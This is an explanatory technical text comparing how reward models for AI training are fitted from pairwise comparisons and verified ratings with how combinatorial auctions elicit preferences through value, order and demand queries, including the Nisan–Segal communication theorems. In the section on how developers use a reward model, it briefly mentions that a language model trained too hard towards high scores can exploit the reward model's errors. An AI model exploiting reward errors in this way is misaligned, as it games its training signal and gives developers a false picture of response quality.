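# Combining pairwise comparisons with verified ratings in reward modelling: what auction theory on preference elicitation suggests

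## Comparisons, ratings and reward models, and how auctions ask about preferences

A reward model scores the responses an AI system might produce, giving higher numbers to those that people would judge better. Developers fit it to the judgements of labellers, who are paid to assess AI responses, and then use its scores to train the AI system. Because every judgement takes a labeller's time, a developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether to ask for quick comparisons ("A is better than B"), slower ratings that somebody then checks ("A scores 7, and an expert agrees"), or a mix of the two. Designers of combinatorial auctions, in which bidders compete for sets of items, have studied a similar choice between kinds of question since about 2000. Whether their results carry over depends on how closely the two settings match, so this section defines the terms needed to compare them.

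### How developers use a reward model

Reward models are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model that can already predict text on good answers that people have written. They then collect judgements about the model's own responses and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses with higher reward. The second stage exists largely because judging is easier than writing. Few people can write an ideal answer, and for qualities like tone there is no single right answer, but most people can tell which of two drafts is better.

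Engineers usually build the reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with a small layer that returns one number. For a prompt x and a response y, that number is the reward r(x, y).

The last stage does not simply push the reward as high as it will go. The reward model has errors, and a language model that training drives too hard towards high scores can end up with responses that exploit those errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the earlier, fine-tuned model:

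average reward − τ × (distance from the earlier model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. As Liu and colleagues show, the best solution has a simple form:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/τ)

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the responses' probabilities, because the extra factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Changing the gaps between rewards does change them. With τ = 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 7.4, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by about 55. So a reward model that ranks every response correctly can still train the wrong behaviour if the gaps are wrong. This kind of training uses both ordinal information, which gives only an order,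 and cardinal information, which also gives amounts.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, the best-known way to do this, fits the language model to the comparisons in one step, but it uses the same formula to turn comparisons into amounts.

### From comparisons to numbers: the Bradley–Terry model

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

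P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the gap is zero. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a model of noisy judgement. Each time a labeller compares two responses, they perceive each one's true reward plus a random error, and they choose the one that looks better. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the logistic formula follows exactly. There is no strong reason to think that human errors have that shape. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of an online course on training with human feedback.

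If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the gap is 1. Labellers then choose A about 73% of the time, since σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73. With a gap of 3, they would choose A about 95% of the time.

Training runs this reasoning backwards, from choices to rewards. For each pair, the training loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the current rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B and the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs, which widens gaps that the labels support and narrows gaps that they contradict.

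One comparison shows only which response is preferred, but many comparisons of the same pair can also show by how much. If 73 of 100 labellers choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(73/27), or about 1. This estimate depends on the labellers disagreeing. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows, so the data put no upper limit on it. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the probability of choosing A is a logistic function of the gap.

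Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward scale. Rewards of 2 and 1 fit the data just as well as rewards of 102 and 101. Zeng and colleagues note that no single reward function fits the comparisons best unless the reward of some reference response is already known. A rating could in principle supply that reward.

### Four kinds of label

Lambert's course has an example that will do for all the definitions. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short, blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B puts it down to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". A labeller could give any of the following:

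- A comparison is a judgement of which response is better, with no amount attached. Here: A is better than B.
- An absolute rating is a score for one response on a fixed scale. A might get 5 out of 5 and B might get 2. The labeller need not see the other response at all. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the coarsest version.
- A verified rating is an absolute rating that has also passed a check against a second labeller, an expert or a known correct answer. A physicist might confirm that A has the scattering right before the 5 stands. The check makes it more costly.
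- A preference-strength rating is a number for how much better one response is than the other, such as "A is better by 3 points". It lies between a comparison and an absolute rating, since it has an amount but no zero point.

Some responses take much less effort to check than others. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert gives examples that take almost none: a short program can test whether a response uses only lower-case letters, as the prompt asked, and a mathematics problem may have a known solution. No program can test the kindness of a reply in the same way.

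Developers often collect ratings of preference strength. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Most developers then discard the strength and keep only which response won. Meta made an exception for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the reward gap inside the loss. If the chosen response was rated 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin was 3 and the loss became −log σ(gap − 3). At a gap of 1, this raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13 and pushes the model much harder to widen the gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it at scale.

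A score out of 5 also may not be a real amount. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that it isn't, because a response that scores 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as one that scores 1. The paper proposes asking labellers how much they would pay to get one response instead of the other, on the ground that five dollars are worth five times as much as one dollar. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) similarly point out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. Verification helps with mistakes but probably less with this problem, because two labellers can agree that a response deserves a 4 without having any fixed idea of what separates a 4 from a 3.

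### The budget constraint

Whatever the mix of labels, the developer has to stay within the budget:

(number of comparisons × cost of one comparison) + (number of ratings × cost of one rating) ≤ budget

In an invented example, a comparison takes 1 minute of paid time and a verified rating takes 5. A developer who has 1,000 minutes can collect 1,000 comparisons, 200 verified ratings, or 500 comparisons and 100 verified ratings. To justify its use, each verified rating must be at least as valuable as the five comparisons it replaces.

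Much of the statistical work on labelling budgets, which Liu and colleagues review, is about choosing which pair to show next, and to which labeller, when all the labels are comparisons. A few recent papers let the developer choose between kinds of label. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) use the same constraint as above and vary the share of the budget that goes to comparisons. But their relative costs are the reverse of those above. In the simulations where a mix does best, a comparison costs three or eight times as much as a rating, because the person has to keep two items in mind at once. Goldberger and Rudi give each kind of label its own cost and likewise note that ratings can cost less.

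These assumptions concern quick, unchecked ratings, so they are consistent with verified ratings being expensive. They do imply that the expense comes from the verification rather than the rating itself, though real labelling times vary with the task. They also affect which labels to collect first. Both papers use ratings early, to get a rough picture of which items are good, and then use comparisons on the leading items. Search-then-verify uses cheap questions to find good candidates and expensive ones to check them, so it starts with comparisons when those are cheap and verified ratings are expensive. The principle is the same in both cases, but the role of each type of label depends on their relative costs.

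### A combinatorial auction with two bidders

In a combinatorial auction, an auctioneer sells several items at once and bidders can bid on sets of items, called bundles. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) lists radio spectrum licences, television advertising slots, and airport take-off and landing slots among its uses. The format is useful when an item's value depends on what comes with it. For example, a landing slot is worth little to an airline without a matching take-off slot.

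Each bidder has a valuation, a function that gives their value for every bundle. Blumrosen and Nisan (2005), in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, describe the usual goal as dividing the items to maximize the bidders' total value. They also assume that an extra item never makes a bundle worth less, since the bidder could throw it away.

The smallest interesting case has two bidders and two items. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, use these valuations:

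| Bundle | Value to bidder 1 | Value to bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 8 | 9 |
| A alone | 4 | 1 |
| B alone | 3 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Preferences are additive when the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. These bidders' preferences are not additive. Bidder 1 values the two items at 8 together but at a total of 7 separately, and bidder 2 values them at 9 together and a total of 7 separately.

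There are four ways to hand out both items. Giving both to bidder 1 yields 8, and giving both to bidder 2 yields 9. Giving B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2 yields 3 + 1 = 4. The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total of 4 + 6 = 10. Efficiency is the total value of an allocation as a share of the highest possible total, so giving both items to bidder 2 would be 90% efficient. Both bidders value the pair most, but neither gets it in the best allocation.

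This is easy with the whole table, but the auctioneer starts without it, and it grows quickly with the number of items. With 20 items, each bidder has 1,048,575 non-empty bundles to value, and valuing even one can take real effort. So the auctioneer has to choose which questions to ask, and there are three main kinds.

A value query asks what a bundle is worth. Asked about B alone, bidder 2 answers 6.

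An order query asks which of two bundles the bidder prefers. When bidder 1 is asked to choose between A alone and B alone, they answer A, but the auctioneer doesn't learn how much better A is. Hudson and Sandholm included order queries because a bidder may find it hard to value a bundle but easy to tell which of two they prefer. In their simulations, they counted each order query as a tenth of a value query.

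In a demand query, the auctioneer states a price for each item and asks which bundle the bidder wants most at those prices. Suppose A costs 3.5 and B costs 5. For bidder 1, A alone leaves a surplus of 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, B alone leaves 3 − 5 = −2, the pair leaves 8 − 8.5 = −0.5, and buying nothing leaves 0, so bidder 1 answers A. If the prices were 2 and 3, bidder 1 would answer with the pair, for a surplus of 3.

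Real auctions mostly use the last kind. Governments, for example, have used the combinatorial clock auction for many spectrum sales. The auctioneer announces prices, each bidder names the bundle they want, and the auctioneer raises the price of any item that too many bidders have asked for. In a second phase, bidders can state values for further bundles.

### Matching auction queries to labels

The proposal is that a developer who buys labels stands roughly where the auctioneer stands. The parts would line up like this:

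| Auction | Reward modelling | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle | Response to a prompt | Bundles share items in a known way; responses are free text |
| Valuation | Reward | Each bidder has their own valuation; a standard reward model has one reward for all labellers |
| Value query | Absolute rating, ideally verified | Bidders answer in money; labellers answer on a scale with no fixed unit |
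| Order query | Comparison | Auction models usually assume exact answers; labellers make errors |

This is a hypothesis, and the third column lists several reasons to doubt it. Errors are perhaps the most interesting, because they can mislead the developer but also provide information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the developer infers the size of a gap from how inconsistent the answers are. If bidders always answer order queries correctly, an auctioneer can't learn the size of a gap this way, however many queries they answer. The aims also differ, because the auctioneer needs one good allocation and can ignore any value that doesn't affect it, while the developer needs a function that will score responses no labeller has seen.

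The demand query is missing from the table because no common label corresponds to it. Like a comparison, it has a person pick what they like best without stating a value. But a comparison offers two responses, whereas a demand query offers every possible bundle, which with 20 items means more than a million. A demand query also includes prices, which let the auctioneer infer limits on what items are worth to the bidder. When bidder 1 chose A at prices of 3.5 for A and 5 for B, the auctioneer could infer that A is worth at least 3.5 to this bidder and that adding B to it is worth at most 5. The label "A is better than B" supports neither inference. Some image generators let users pick the best of several pictures, which gives them more options than a comparison but still no prices. The willingness-to-pay question in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* involves money but covers only two responses.

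The three kinds of query differ greatly in how much they can reveal, and Blumrosen and Nisan note that most multi-round auction designs depend on demand queries. A developer would therefore need further argument before applying theorems about those auctions to comparisons.

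## Finding the best allocation and verifying it: the Nisan–Segal theorems

An auctioneer who wants the best allocation has to find it and verify that nothing better exists. Noam Nisan, a computer scientist, and Ilya Segal, an economist, studied both tasks in a pair of papers. Proving an allocation optimal amounts to announcing prices that support it, so demand queries suit that task well. But finding the allocation with demand queries can take exponentially more communication than with better-chosen questions.

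### Finding an answer and checking a proof

The theorems measure communication in bits and assume that every bidder answers truthfully. In deterministic communication, the bidders take turns sending messages. Each message depends only on the sender's own valuation and the messages so far, and the exchange ends with an allocation. The amount of communication is the number of bits the exchange needs in the worst case.

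Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, gives an example. Two bidders compete for one object, and each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Announcing both values takes 4 bits, but 2 bits are enough to find the best allocation. Bidder 1 says "low" for 0 or 1 and "high" for 2 or 3. Bidder 2 then names the winner, taking the object after "low" unless it is worth 0 to them, and after "high" only if it is worth 3. The object always goes to a bidder who values it at least as much as the other does.

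In nondeterministic communication, nobody has to search. An oracle who already knows every valuation announces an allocation together with a proof. Each bidder accepts or rejects the announcement by looking only at their own valuation. If everyone accepts, an outsider who knows nothing about the valuations must be able to conclude that the allocation is optimal. In the one-object example, the oracle might announce that bidder 2 gets the object at a price of 1. Bidder 2 accepts if the object is worth at least 1 to them, and bidder 1 accepts if it is worth at most 1. (Despite the name, nothing here is random.)

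No real auction has an oracle, but the idea gives a lower limit on how much communication a search needs. The record of any successful deterministic exchange would also work as a proof, because each bidder could check that the messages in their name are the ones they would have sent. So if even the shortest proof takes a lot of communication, no sequence of questions can be guaranteed to find the answer with less.

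The length of a proof depends heavily on the claim. Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), describe two people who each hold a string of n bits. An oracle can prove to them that their strings differ by naming one position and saying who has the 1 there, which takes about log₂ n + 1 bits. Proving that the strings are the same takes at least n bits. For strings of 1,024 bits, a proof of difference takes about 11 bits and a proof of equality at least 1,024. One example is enough to prove that something exists, but a proof that no exception exists has to cover every place where one could be. Proving that an allocation is optimal is the harder kind of task, because it means showing that no better allocation exists.

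### Why a proof of optimality contains prices

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, worked out what such a proof has to contain. Suppose each bidder faces a price for every bundle, and the prices may differ between bidders. These prices support an allocation if they meet two conditions:

- every bidder most wants the bundle that the allocation gives them, and
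- no other allocation would bring in more revenue at those prices.

The two-item auction from the previous section has supporting prices of 3.5 for A and 5 for B. Bidder 1 most wants A, which gives them a surplus of 0.5. Bidder 2 would get a surplus of 1 from B, 0.5 from the pair, −2.5 from A and 0 from nothing, so they most want B. The seller earns 8.5 from selling both items, the most they can earn at these prices.

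These facts prove that no allocation is worth more than 10, which is the value of the proposed one. In any other allocation, bidder 1's bundle is worth at most its price plus 0.5 to them, or they would have asked for it. Bidder 2's bundle is likewise worth at most its price plus 1. The prices of the two bundles add up to at most 8.5, so the total value is at most 8.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 10. The auctioneer needs one demand query per bidder to confirm this, and never has to learn what the pair is worth to either bidder.

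Economists already knew that supporting prices are enough to prove an allocation optimal. Nisan and Segal showed that they are also necessary, because any other valid proof has such prices hidden in it. Take some message that proves allocation k* optimal, and consider all the valuations with which bidder i would accept it. For each alternative allocation k, set

price of k to bidder i = the largest gain that any of these valuations gives bidder i from switching from k* to k

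and set the price of k* to zero. No bidder who accepts the message can then gain by switching, because the price takes away at least the whole gain. That is the first condition.

The second follows because each bidder decides alone whether to accept the message. Any accepting valuation of bidder 1 can therefore occur with any accepting valuation of bidder 2, including the pair under which each bidder gains most from switching from k* to k. The message proves k* optimal for this pair too, so the two largest gains sum to at most zero, and the revenue from k is no higher than the revenue from k*.

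The 2-bit protocol above has this property, although neither bidder mentions a price. It can end in four ways, and each ending implies a supporting price of 0, 1, 2 or 3. For example, if bidder 1 says "low" and bidder 2 takes the object, the price is 1. All four prices are necessary. When both bidders value the object at 2, for instance, only a price of 2 is acceptable to both the winner and the loser. A proof therefore needs at least four different messages, which require at least 2 bits, so in this example finding the best allocation takes no more bits than proving that it is best.

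### A price for every bundle

One price per item was enough in the earlier two-item auction, but often it isn't enough. Suppose bidder 1 values a pair of items at 3 and either item alone at 0, while bidder 2 values any non-empty bundle at 2. The best allocation gives both items to bidder 1. To stop bidder 2 from wanting an item, each has to cost at least 2. The pair then costs at least 4, and bidder 1 no longer wants it. Prices on bundles solve the problem. Bidder 1 could face a price of 2.5 for the pair and 0 for a single item, and bidder 2 a price of 2.5 for any non-empty bundle.

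With L items there are 2^L − 1 non-empty bundles. Nisan and Segal proved that for general valuations a proof may need a separate price for every one of them. Their argument pairs any valuation v with a mirror image, in which a bundle is worth whatever v would lose by giving it up:

mirror value of S = v(all items) − v(all items except S)

Bidder 1 from the two-item auction values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 8. The mirror bidder values A at 8 − 3 = 5, B at 8 − 4 = 4 and the pair at 8. The total value is 8 however the auctioneer divides the items between them.

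When every allocation ties, the differences between supporting prices must exactly equal the differences in value. If a price allowed a bidder even slightly more surplus from the proposed bundle than from another, someone else's condition would fail, because the surpluses and the revenue always add up to the same total. Anyone who sees the prices can therefore work out the whole valuation. Since v could be any valuation, the oracle needs as many numbers as it takes to describe one bidder completely, which is 1,073,741,823 for 30 items.

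For two bidders, this limit is exact. Bidder 1 could announce a full valuation, which takes that many numbers, and bidder 2 could then choose the best allocation. Even an all-knowing oracle would need as many numbers.

### Approximate answers and restricted preferences

With N bidders, an auctioneer can guarantee at least 1/N of the best total value by selling all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder. Nisan and Segal showed that with two bidders, guaranteeing more than half takes at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items. For 40 items this is about 138 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, which they calculate would take a typist 164 years. With more bidders, guaranteeing more than 1/N still takes an exponential number of bits when there are many items for each bidder.

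When there are many bidders, simple methods can do better than the single bundle. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) gives the current results for a feasible amount of communication, meaning one polynomial in the number of items. For general valuations, the best guaranteed share is roughly 1/√L, which still shrinks towards zero as items are added.

The results are much better when the auctioneer knows something about the form of the valuations. One much-studied form is submodular, meaning that an item adds less value the more the bidder already has. In 2006, Nisan and Segal could guarantee half of the best total for such bidders and could not rule out getting arbitrarily close to all of it. Later work ruled that out, and according to Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct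 Bidders*, the best possible guarantee is between 63% and 82%.

| What the auctioneer knows about valuations | Cost of the exact optimum | What less communication can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Only that extra items never hurt | 2^L − 1 numbers for two bidders | Half of the best total for two bidders |
| Each item adds less the more a bidder has | Exponential in L | Between 63% and 82% of the best total |
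| Values are additive | L prices, one per item | The exact optimum |
| Items are identical, so only the number matters | L numbers for two bidders | Any share below 100%, with bits that grow like log L |

The third row also holds for somewhat more general preferences, in which raising one item's price never makes a bidder drop another item. Outside such classes, the communication burden comes mainly from how items affect each other's value.

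All these are worst cases, and typical auctions might be easier. Nisan and Segal therefore also constructed probability distributions of correlated valuations for which beating the single-bundle sale even on average takes exponential communication. For two bidders with independent valuations, they proved the weaker result that reaching 99.5% of the best expected total value takes exponential communication for some distributions. They do not claim that either kind of distribution is realistic, so these results leave open how hard a typical auction is. They compare their results to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which did not make voting useless but led researchers to ask where particular voting rules work well. They think anyone who proposes an auction design should have to say which preferences it works for.

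### Proofs without money

In the 2006 survey, Segal describes a more general result, published in full the following year, that includes prices as one case. Each person receives a set of options, called a budget set, and says whether they prefer any of them to the proposed outcome. If nobody does, and the budget sets are large enough between them, the outcome is verified. For a wide class of goals, the least informative proof possible is always equivalent to giving people budget sets. The class includes approximate efficiency, allocations in which nobody envies anybody else, and stable matchings of workers to firms.

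A matching is stable if no firm and group of workers would all rather drop their present partners and work together. To prove stability, the oracle puts every unmatched firm–worker pair in either the firm's budget set or the worker's, and that party confirms that they don't prefer the pair. With 100 firms and 100 workers, this takes roughly 10,000 bits and no prices. Finding a stable matching is not much harder if firms regard workers as substitutes. A well-known procedure, in which one side makes offers and the other holds on to the best so far, needs at most about 400,000 bits. A firm would need vastly more bits to describe its preferences over every possible group of workers.

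Budget sets can't verify an allocation for every goal. Suppose an object should go to whichever of two bidders values it less. A winner who accepts a price will still accept it if their value rises above the other bidder's, even though the object should then go to the other bidder. Prices or budget sets can prove that an allocation is right only if the goal still favours that allocation when people come to like it more relative to the alternatives.

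### A search that demand queries make slow

*Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries* (Nisan and Segal, 2004; published 2005) showed that demand queries can be a very inefficient way to search for the best allocation. They are a natural choice because supporting prices are exactly what a proof needs, and most multi-round auctions use them.

Nisan and Segal consider two bidders and an even number of items. To each bidder, a bundle with fewer than half of the items is worth 0, a bundle with more than half is worth 1, and a bundle with exactly half is worth either 0 or 1, depending on the bidder. The auctioneer can get a total of 1 by giving everything to one bidder, but can only reach 2 by splitting the items evenly so that each bidder gets a half they value at 1.

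Let k be the number of even splits. With 20 items, k = 184,756. Everyone knows in advance that each bidder is happy with more than half of these splits. At least one split must therefore suit both bidders, and the problem is to find it.

A fast protocol repeatedly halves the list of candidate splits. At each step, it divides the remaining splits into two groups of nearly equal size and asks each bidder how many splits in each group suit them. It then keeps a group in which the two bidders' counts add up to more than the group's size, because at least one split in that group must suit both bidders. At least one group always passes this test, because the counts for the whole list add up to more than its length.

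With four items there are six even splits. Suppose splits 1, 2, 3 and 5 suit bidder 1, and splits 2, 4, 5 and 6 suit bidder 2. For splits 1 to 3, the bidders report counts of 3 and 1. These add up to 4, which is more than the number of splits in the group, so the protocol can keep this group. It then divides the group into splits 1 and 2, and split 3. The counts for splits 1 and 2 are 2 and 1, which add up to more than 2, so it keeps them. Finally, it checks each of the two splits separately. Only bidder 1 likes split 1, but both bidders like split 2, so split 2 is the answer.

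With 20 items, the protocol takes at most 18 rounds. Each round uses four counts of up to 18 bits, so the total is at most 18 × 4 × 18 = 1,296 bits. Nisan and Segal add that a construction from the theory of logic circuits gives a protocol that uses at most 5.3 × log₂ k bits, or about 93 bits for 20 items.

For comparison, they let the auctioneer use demand queries in a very powerful form, with a separate price for every bundle. The only restriction is that the auctioneer fixes in advance how the bidder must break ties, because a bidder who was free to choose among tied bundles could use the choice to send any information at all. In this setting, a demand query can do the work of a value query. To learn whether bundle S is worth 1, the auctioneer charges 0 for S and 0.5 for everything else, and the bidder asks for S only if it is worth 1. The 2005 version notes that demand queries can easily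 replace order queries here too. One way is to make two bundles free and every other bundle prohibitively expensive. So any limit on demand queries in this problem applies to comparisons and value queries as well. (The reverse replacement can be very costly, since one demand query may take exponentially many value queries.)

Any method using only such queries needs at least k/2 − 1 of them in the worst case to guarantee a total above 1. For 20 items, this is 92,377 queries, compared with 1,296 bits for the halving protocol. For 30 items, it is about 78 million queries, compared with 3,136 bits.

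To prove this, Nisan and Segal imagine an adversary who answers for both bidders and delays choosing their valuations. For each bidder, the adversary keeps a list of the even splits that might still suit that bidder. Both lists start with all k splits.

1. When the auctioneer sends a bidder a demand query, the adversary answers as if every split on that bidder's list suited them.
2. If the answer is a bundle from one of these splits, the adversary crosses that split off the other bidder's list. The auctioneer now knows that it suits one bidder, but it can no longer suit both.
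3. When the auctioneer finally proposes an allocation, the adversary crosses that split off one of the lists too, if it is still on both.

Each query removes at most one split from one list. After fewer than k/2 − 1 queries and the final proposal, both lists still contain more than half of all the splits, as the rules require. The adversary can declare that these lists are the bidders' true valuations. The earlier answers remain correct, because the bundles the bidders asked for have kept their value and the others can only have lost value. But the proposed allocation has a total value of at most 1. Although the adversary chooses the valuations last, the bidders might have had exactly those valuations from the start, and then the auctioneer's method would have failed.

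An oracle could prove the right answer in the same problem with about 18 bits, enough to name one split out of 184,756. Each bidder would then confirm that their half is worth 1. In general, demand queries are sufficient for proofs, because the auctioneer can announce supporting prices and ask each bidder once, and by the 2006 theorem no other kind of proof needs less communication. But searching for the best allocation with demand queries can take exponentially more communication than necessary.

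The gap between proof and search can remain even when the questions are well chosen. In *The Communication Complexity of Local Search*, Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan (2018) studied allocations that the auctioneer can't improve by moving a single item. Two bidders can check such an allocation easily, because there are only as many moves to consider as there are items. But finding one takes an exponential number of bits, even if the bidders have submodular valuations and can send each other any messages they like. Segal points out that the gap can't be more than exponential, because the bidders could try every possible proof until they all accept one.

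### Questions that count

The halving protocol is fast because its question, "how many of these suit you?", covers thousands of bundles at once. A value, order or demand query gives information about far fewer bundles in this problem.

Nisan and Segal mention one kind of ordinal question that also lets the auctioneer count bundles. A rank query asks for the bundle in a given place, such as the 500th, in the bidder's preference order, with ties broken by a list that the auctioneer fixes in advance. All bundles worth 1 are tied for the top, so the bundle ranked 500th is the 500th one on the list that is worth 1. If it comes before position 1,000, at least 500 of the first 1,000 bundles on the list suit the bidder. By trying different ranks, the auctioneer can find the exact count and run the halving protocol. This takes at most 4(log₂ k)³ queries, or about 81,000 for 30 items, compared with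 78 million demand queries.

But rank queries fail in a much simpler auction, where two bidders compete for one object. Each bidder ranks having it above not having it, and no number of rank queries will reveal who values it more, because a ranking contains no amounts to compare between bidders. In the 0-or-1 problem, the auctioneer already knows that the possible values are 0 and 1, and only has to learn which bundles have which value.

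Nisan and Segal left open whether some limited set of questions is enough for every search problem, as demand queries are for every proof. If no such set exists, the right questions will always depend on what kind of preferences the bidders have.

### When guessing works

For some versions of the 0-or-1 problem, guessing works very well. The auctioneer picks an even split at random, asks each bidder whether their half is worth 1, and repeats until both say yes. Each guess takes two value queries.

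Suppose each of the two bidders is happy with a random set of just over half of the splits, drawn independently of the other's. A given split then suits each bidder with probability at least 1/2, and both with probability at least 1/4. The auctioneer therefore needs at most four guesses on average, or eight queries, however many items there are.

If each bidder is happy with at least two thirds of the splits, independence is unnecessary, because at least a third of all splits must then suit both bidders. Random guessing therefore finds such a split in at most three guesses on average, or six queries. Any fixed sequence of demand queries still needs at least k/3 queries in the worst case, which is more than 61,000 for 20 items, because an adversary can choose valuations that make that sequence slow, which it can't do when the guesses are random.

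Guessing fails if good splits are rare. Nisan and Segal also consider a distribution in which each bidder is happy with just over half of the splits, but only two splits suit both. With 20 items, random guessing would take about 61,600 guesses on average. Each bidder is just as easy to please in the eight-query case, but about 46,000 splits suit both bidders there. Cleverer demand queries would not help much with the rarer splits, because Nisan and Segal prove that the average number of queries needed for any given improvement grows nearly in proportion to k.

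### Confirming a score and proving that nothing beats it

Guessing also depends on knowing when to stop. In the 0-or-1 problem, nobody can value a bundle at more than 1, so no allocation can total more than 2. If both bidders say yes, the total is 2, and two value queries have proved the allocation optimal. This is consistent with the theorem about prices, because setting every price to zero supports the allocation. At those prices, each bidder already has the most they could get from any bundle. The oracle doesn't need to announce the prices because everyone can work them out in advance.

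Without the promise that some split suits both bidders, the problem becomes very hard for the same valuations. If no split suits both, the best total is 1, and the oracle has to prove that no split reaches 2. For 20 items, this takes at least 184,756 bits in the worst case, compared with 18 bits for the oracle to name a split that suits both when one exists. Nisan and Segal used these same 0-or-1 valuations to prove their 2006 result about approximation.

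In most auctions, the auctioneer doesn't know the highest possible total, so value queries confirm only the score of the allocation being checked. In the two-item auction, an auctioneer who guesses that bidder 2 should get both items can ask for bidder 2's value and hear 9. That value is correct, but another allocation is worth 10. An auctioneer who guesses that allocation instead will hear 4 and 6, and still won't know whether a better one exists. Supporting prices of 3.5 and 5 would show that none does. Verifying an allocation in Nisan and Segal's sense means showing that no alternative is better, whereas a verified rating confirms the score of one response.

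Sometimes finding the best allocation takes much less communication than proving it optimal. In another of Segal's examples, two people choose from a very large set of options, each worth 0 or 1 to each of them. Suppose there are a trillion options, and each person values any given option at 1 with a probability of one in a billion, independently. Each person then likes about 1,000 options, but the chance that any option suits both is only about one in a million. If one person names an option they like, it is almost certainly the best available, and naming it takes 40 bits. Proving that no option suits both of them, even half of the time, would take more than 1,400 bits. The rule that a proof takes no more communication than a search still holds, because it covers only searches that always succeed, and this one occasionally misses an option that both people like. Segal suggests that this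 may be one reason firms often let a manager decide rather than work out prices.

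## How much demand, value and order queries can reveal

The Nisan–Segal limits hold whatever questions the auctioneer asks. In practice, auctioneers rely on a few standard kinds of query. Blumrosen and Nisan compared these by counting how many queries of one kind it takes to answer one query of another. They treat a method as practical if it uses polynomially many queries, meaning the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of items, bidders and bits in a value. This section uses m for the number of items (L in the previous section) and n for the number of bidders. A demand query sets a price for each item, so a bundle costs the sum of its items' prices.

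### Finding a value with demand queries

An auctioneer can work out what a bundle is worth to a bidder who never states a value. The auctioneer adds the bundle's items one at a time and varies each item's price to find how much it raises the bundle's value. For example, bidder 1 in the two-item auction values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 8. Suppose the auctioneer knows only that all values are whole numbers from 0 to 15.

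1. The auctioneer sets B's price so high that nobody would buy it and asks what the bidder wants when A costs 7.5. The bidder wants nothing. They want A at 3.5, but not at 5.5 or 4.5, so A is worth 4.
2. The auctioneer makes A free and tries the same four prices for B. The bidder takes B as well as A at 3.5 but at none of the higher prices, so B adds 4.

The pair is therefore worth 8, and the auctioneer has used eight demand queries. In general, finding a bundle's value this way takes at most mt queries for m items and t-bit values. For 20 items and values up to about a million, the limit is 400 queries.

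If the auctioneer could price every bundle separately, t queries would be enough, because the auctioneer would only have to search on the price of the pair. But stating a separate price for every bundle can take a very long message. In the journal version of *On the computational power of demand queries* (2009), Blumrosen and Nisan prove that auctions with item prices sometimes need exponentially less communication than auctions where the auctioneer writes out bundle prices.

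The reverse can be infeasible. Suppose bidder 1 values every bundle at 2 per item, except for one hidden bundle of exactly half the items, which is worth 2 more. Bidder 2, whose valuation the auctioneer already knows, values every bundle at 2 per item plus 1. The best allocation gives bidder 1 the hidden bundle and bidder 2 the rest. One demand query can find the hidden bundle. If every item is priced slightly above 2, only that bundle is worth its price to bidder 1, who therefore asks for it.

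A value query about any other ten-item bundle shows only that it isn't the hidden one. With 20 items there are 184,756 such bundles, so the auctioneer may need 184,755 value queries. Order queries do little better, because bidder 1 is indifferent between any two ten-item bundles unless one is the hidden bundle. Each answer therefore rules out at most two bundles, and the auctioneer may need 92,378 comparisons.

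### The bidder does the search

Blumrosen and Nisan's comparison also covers indirect-utility queries, in which the auctioneer states item prices and asks for the largest surplus the bidder could get, but not which bundle gives it. The answer is a single number, as with a value query, yet these queries are about as powerful as demand queries.

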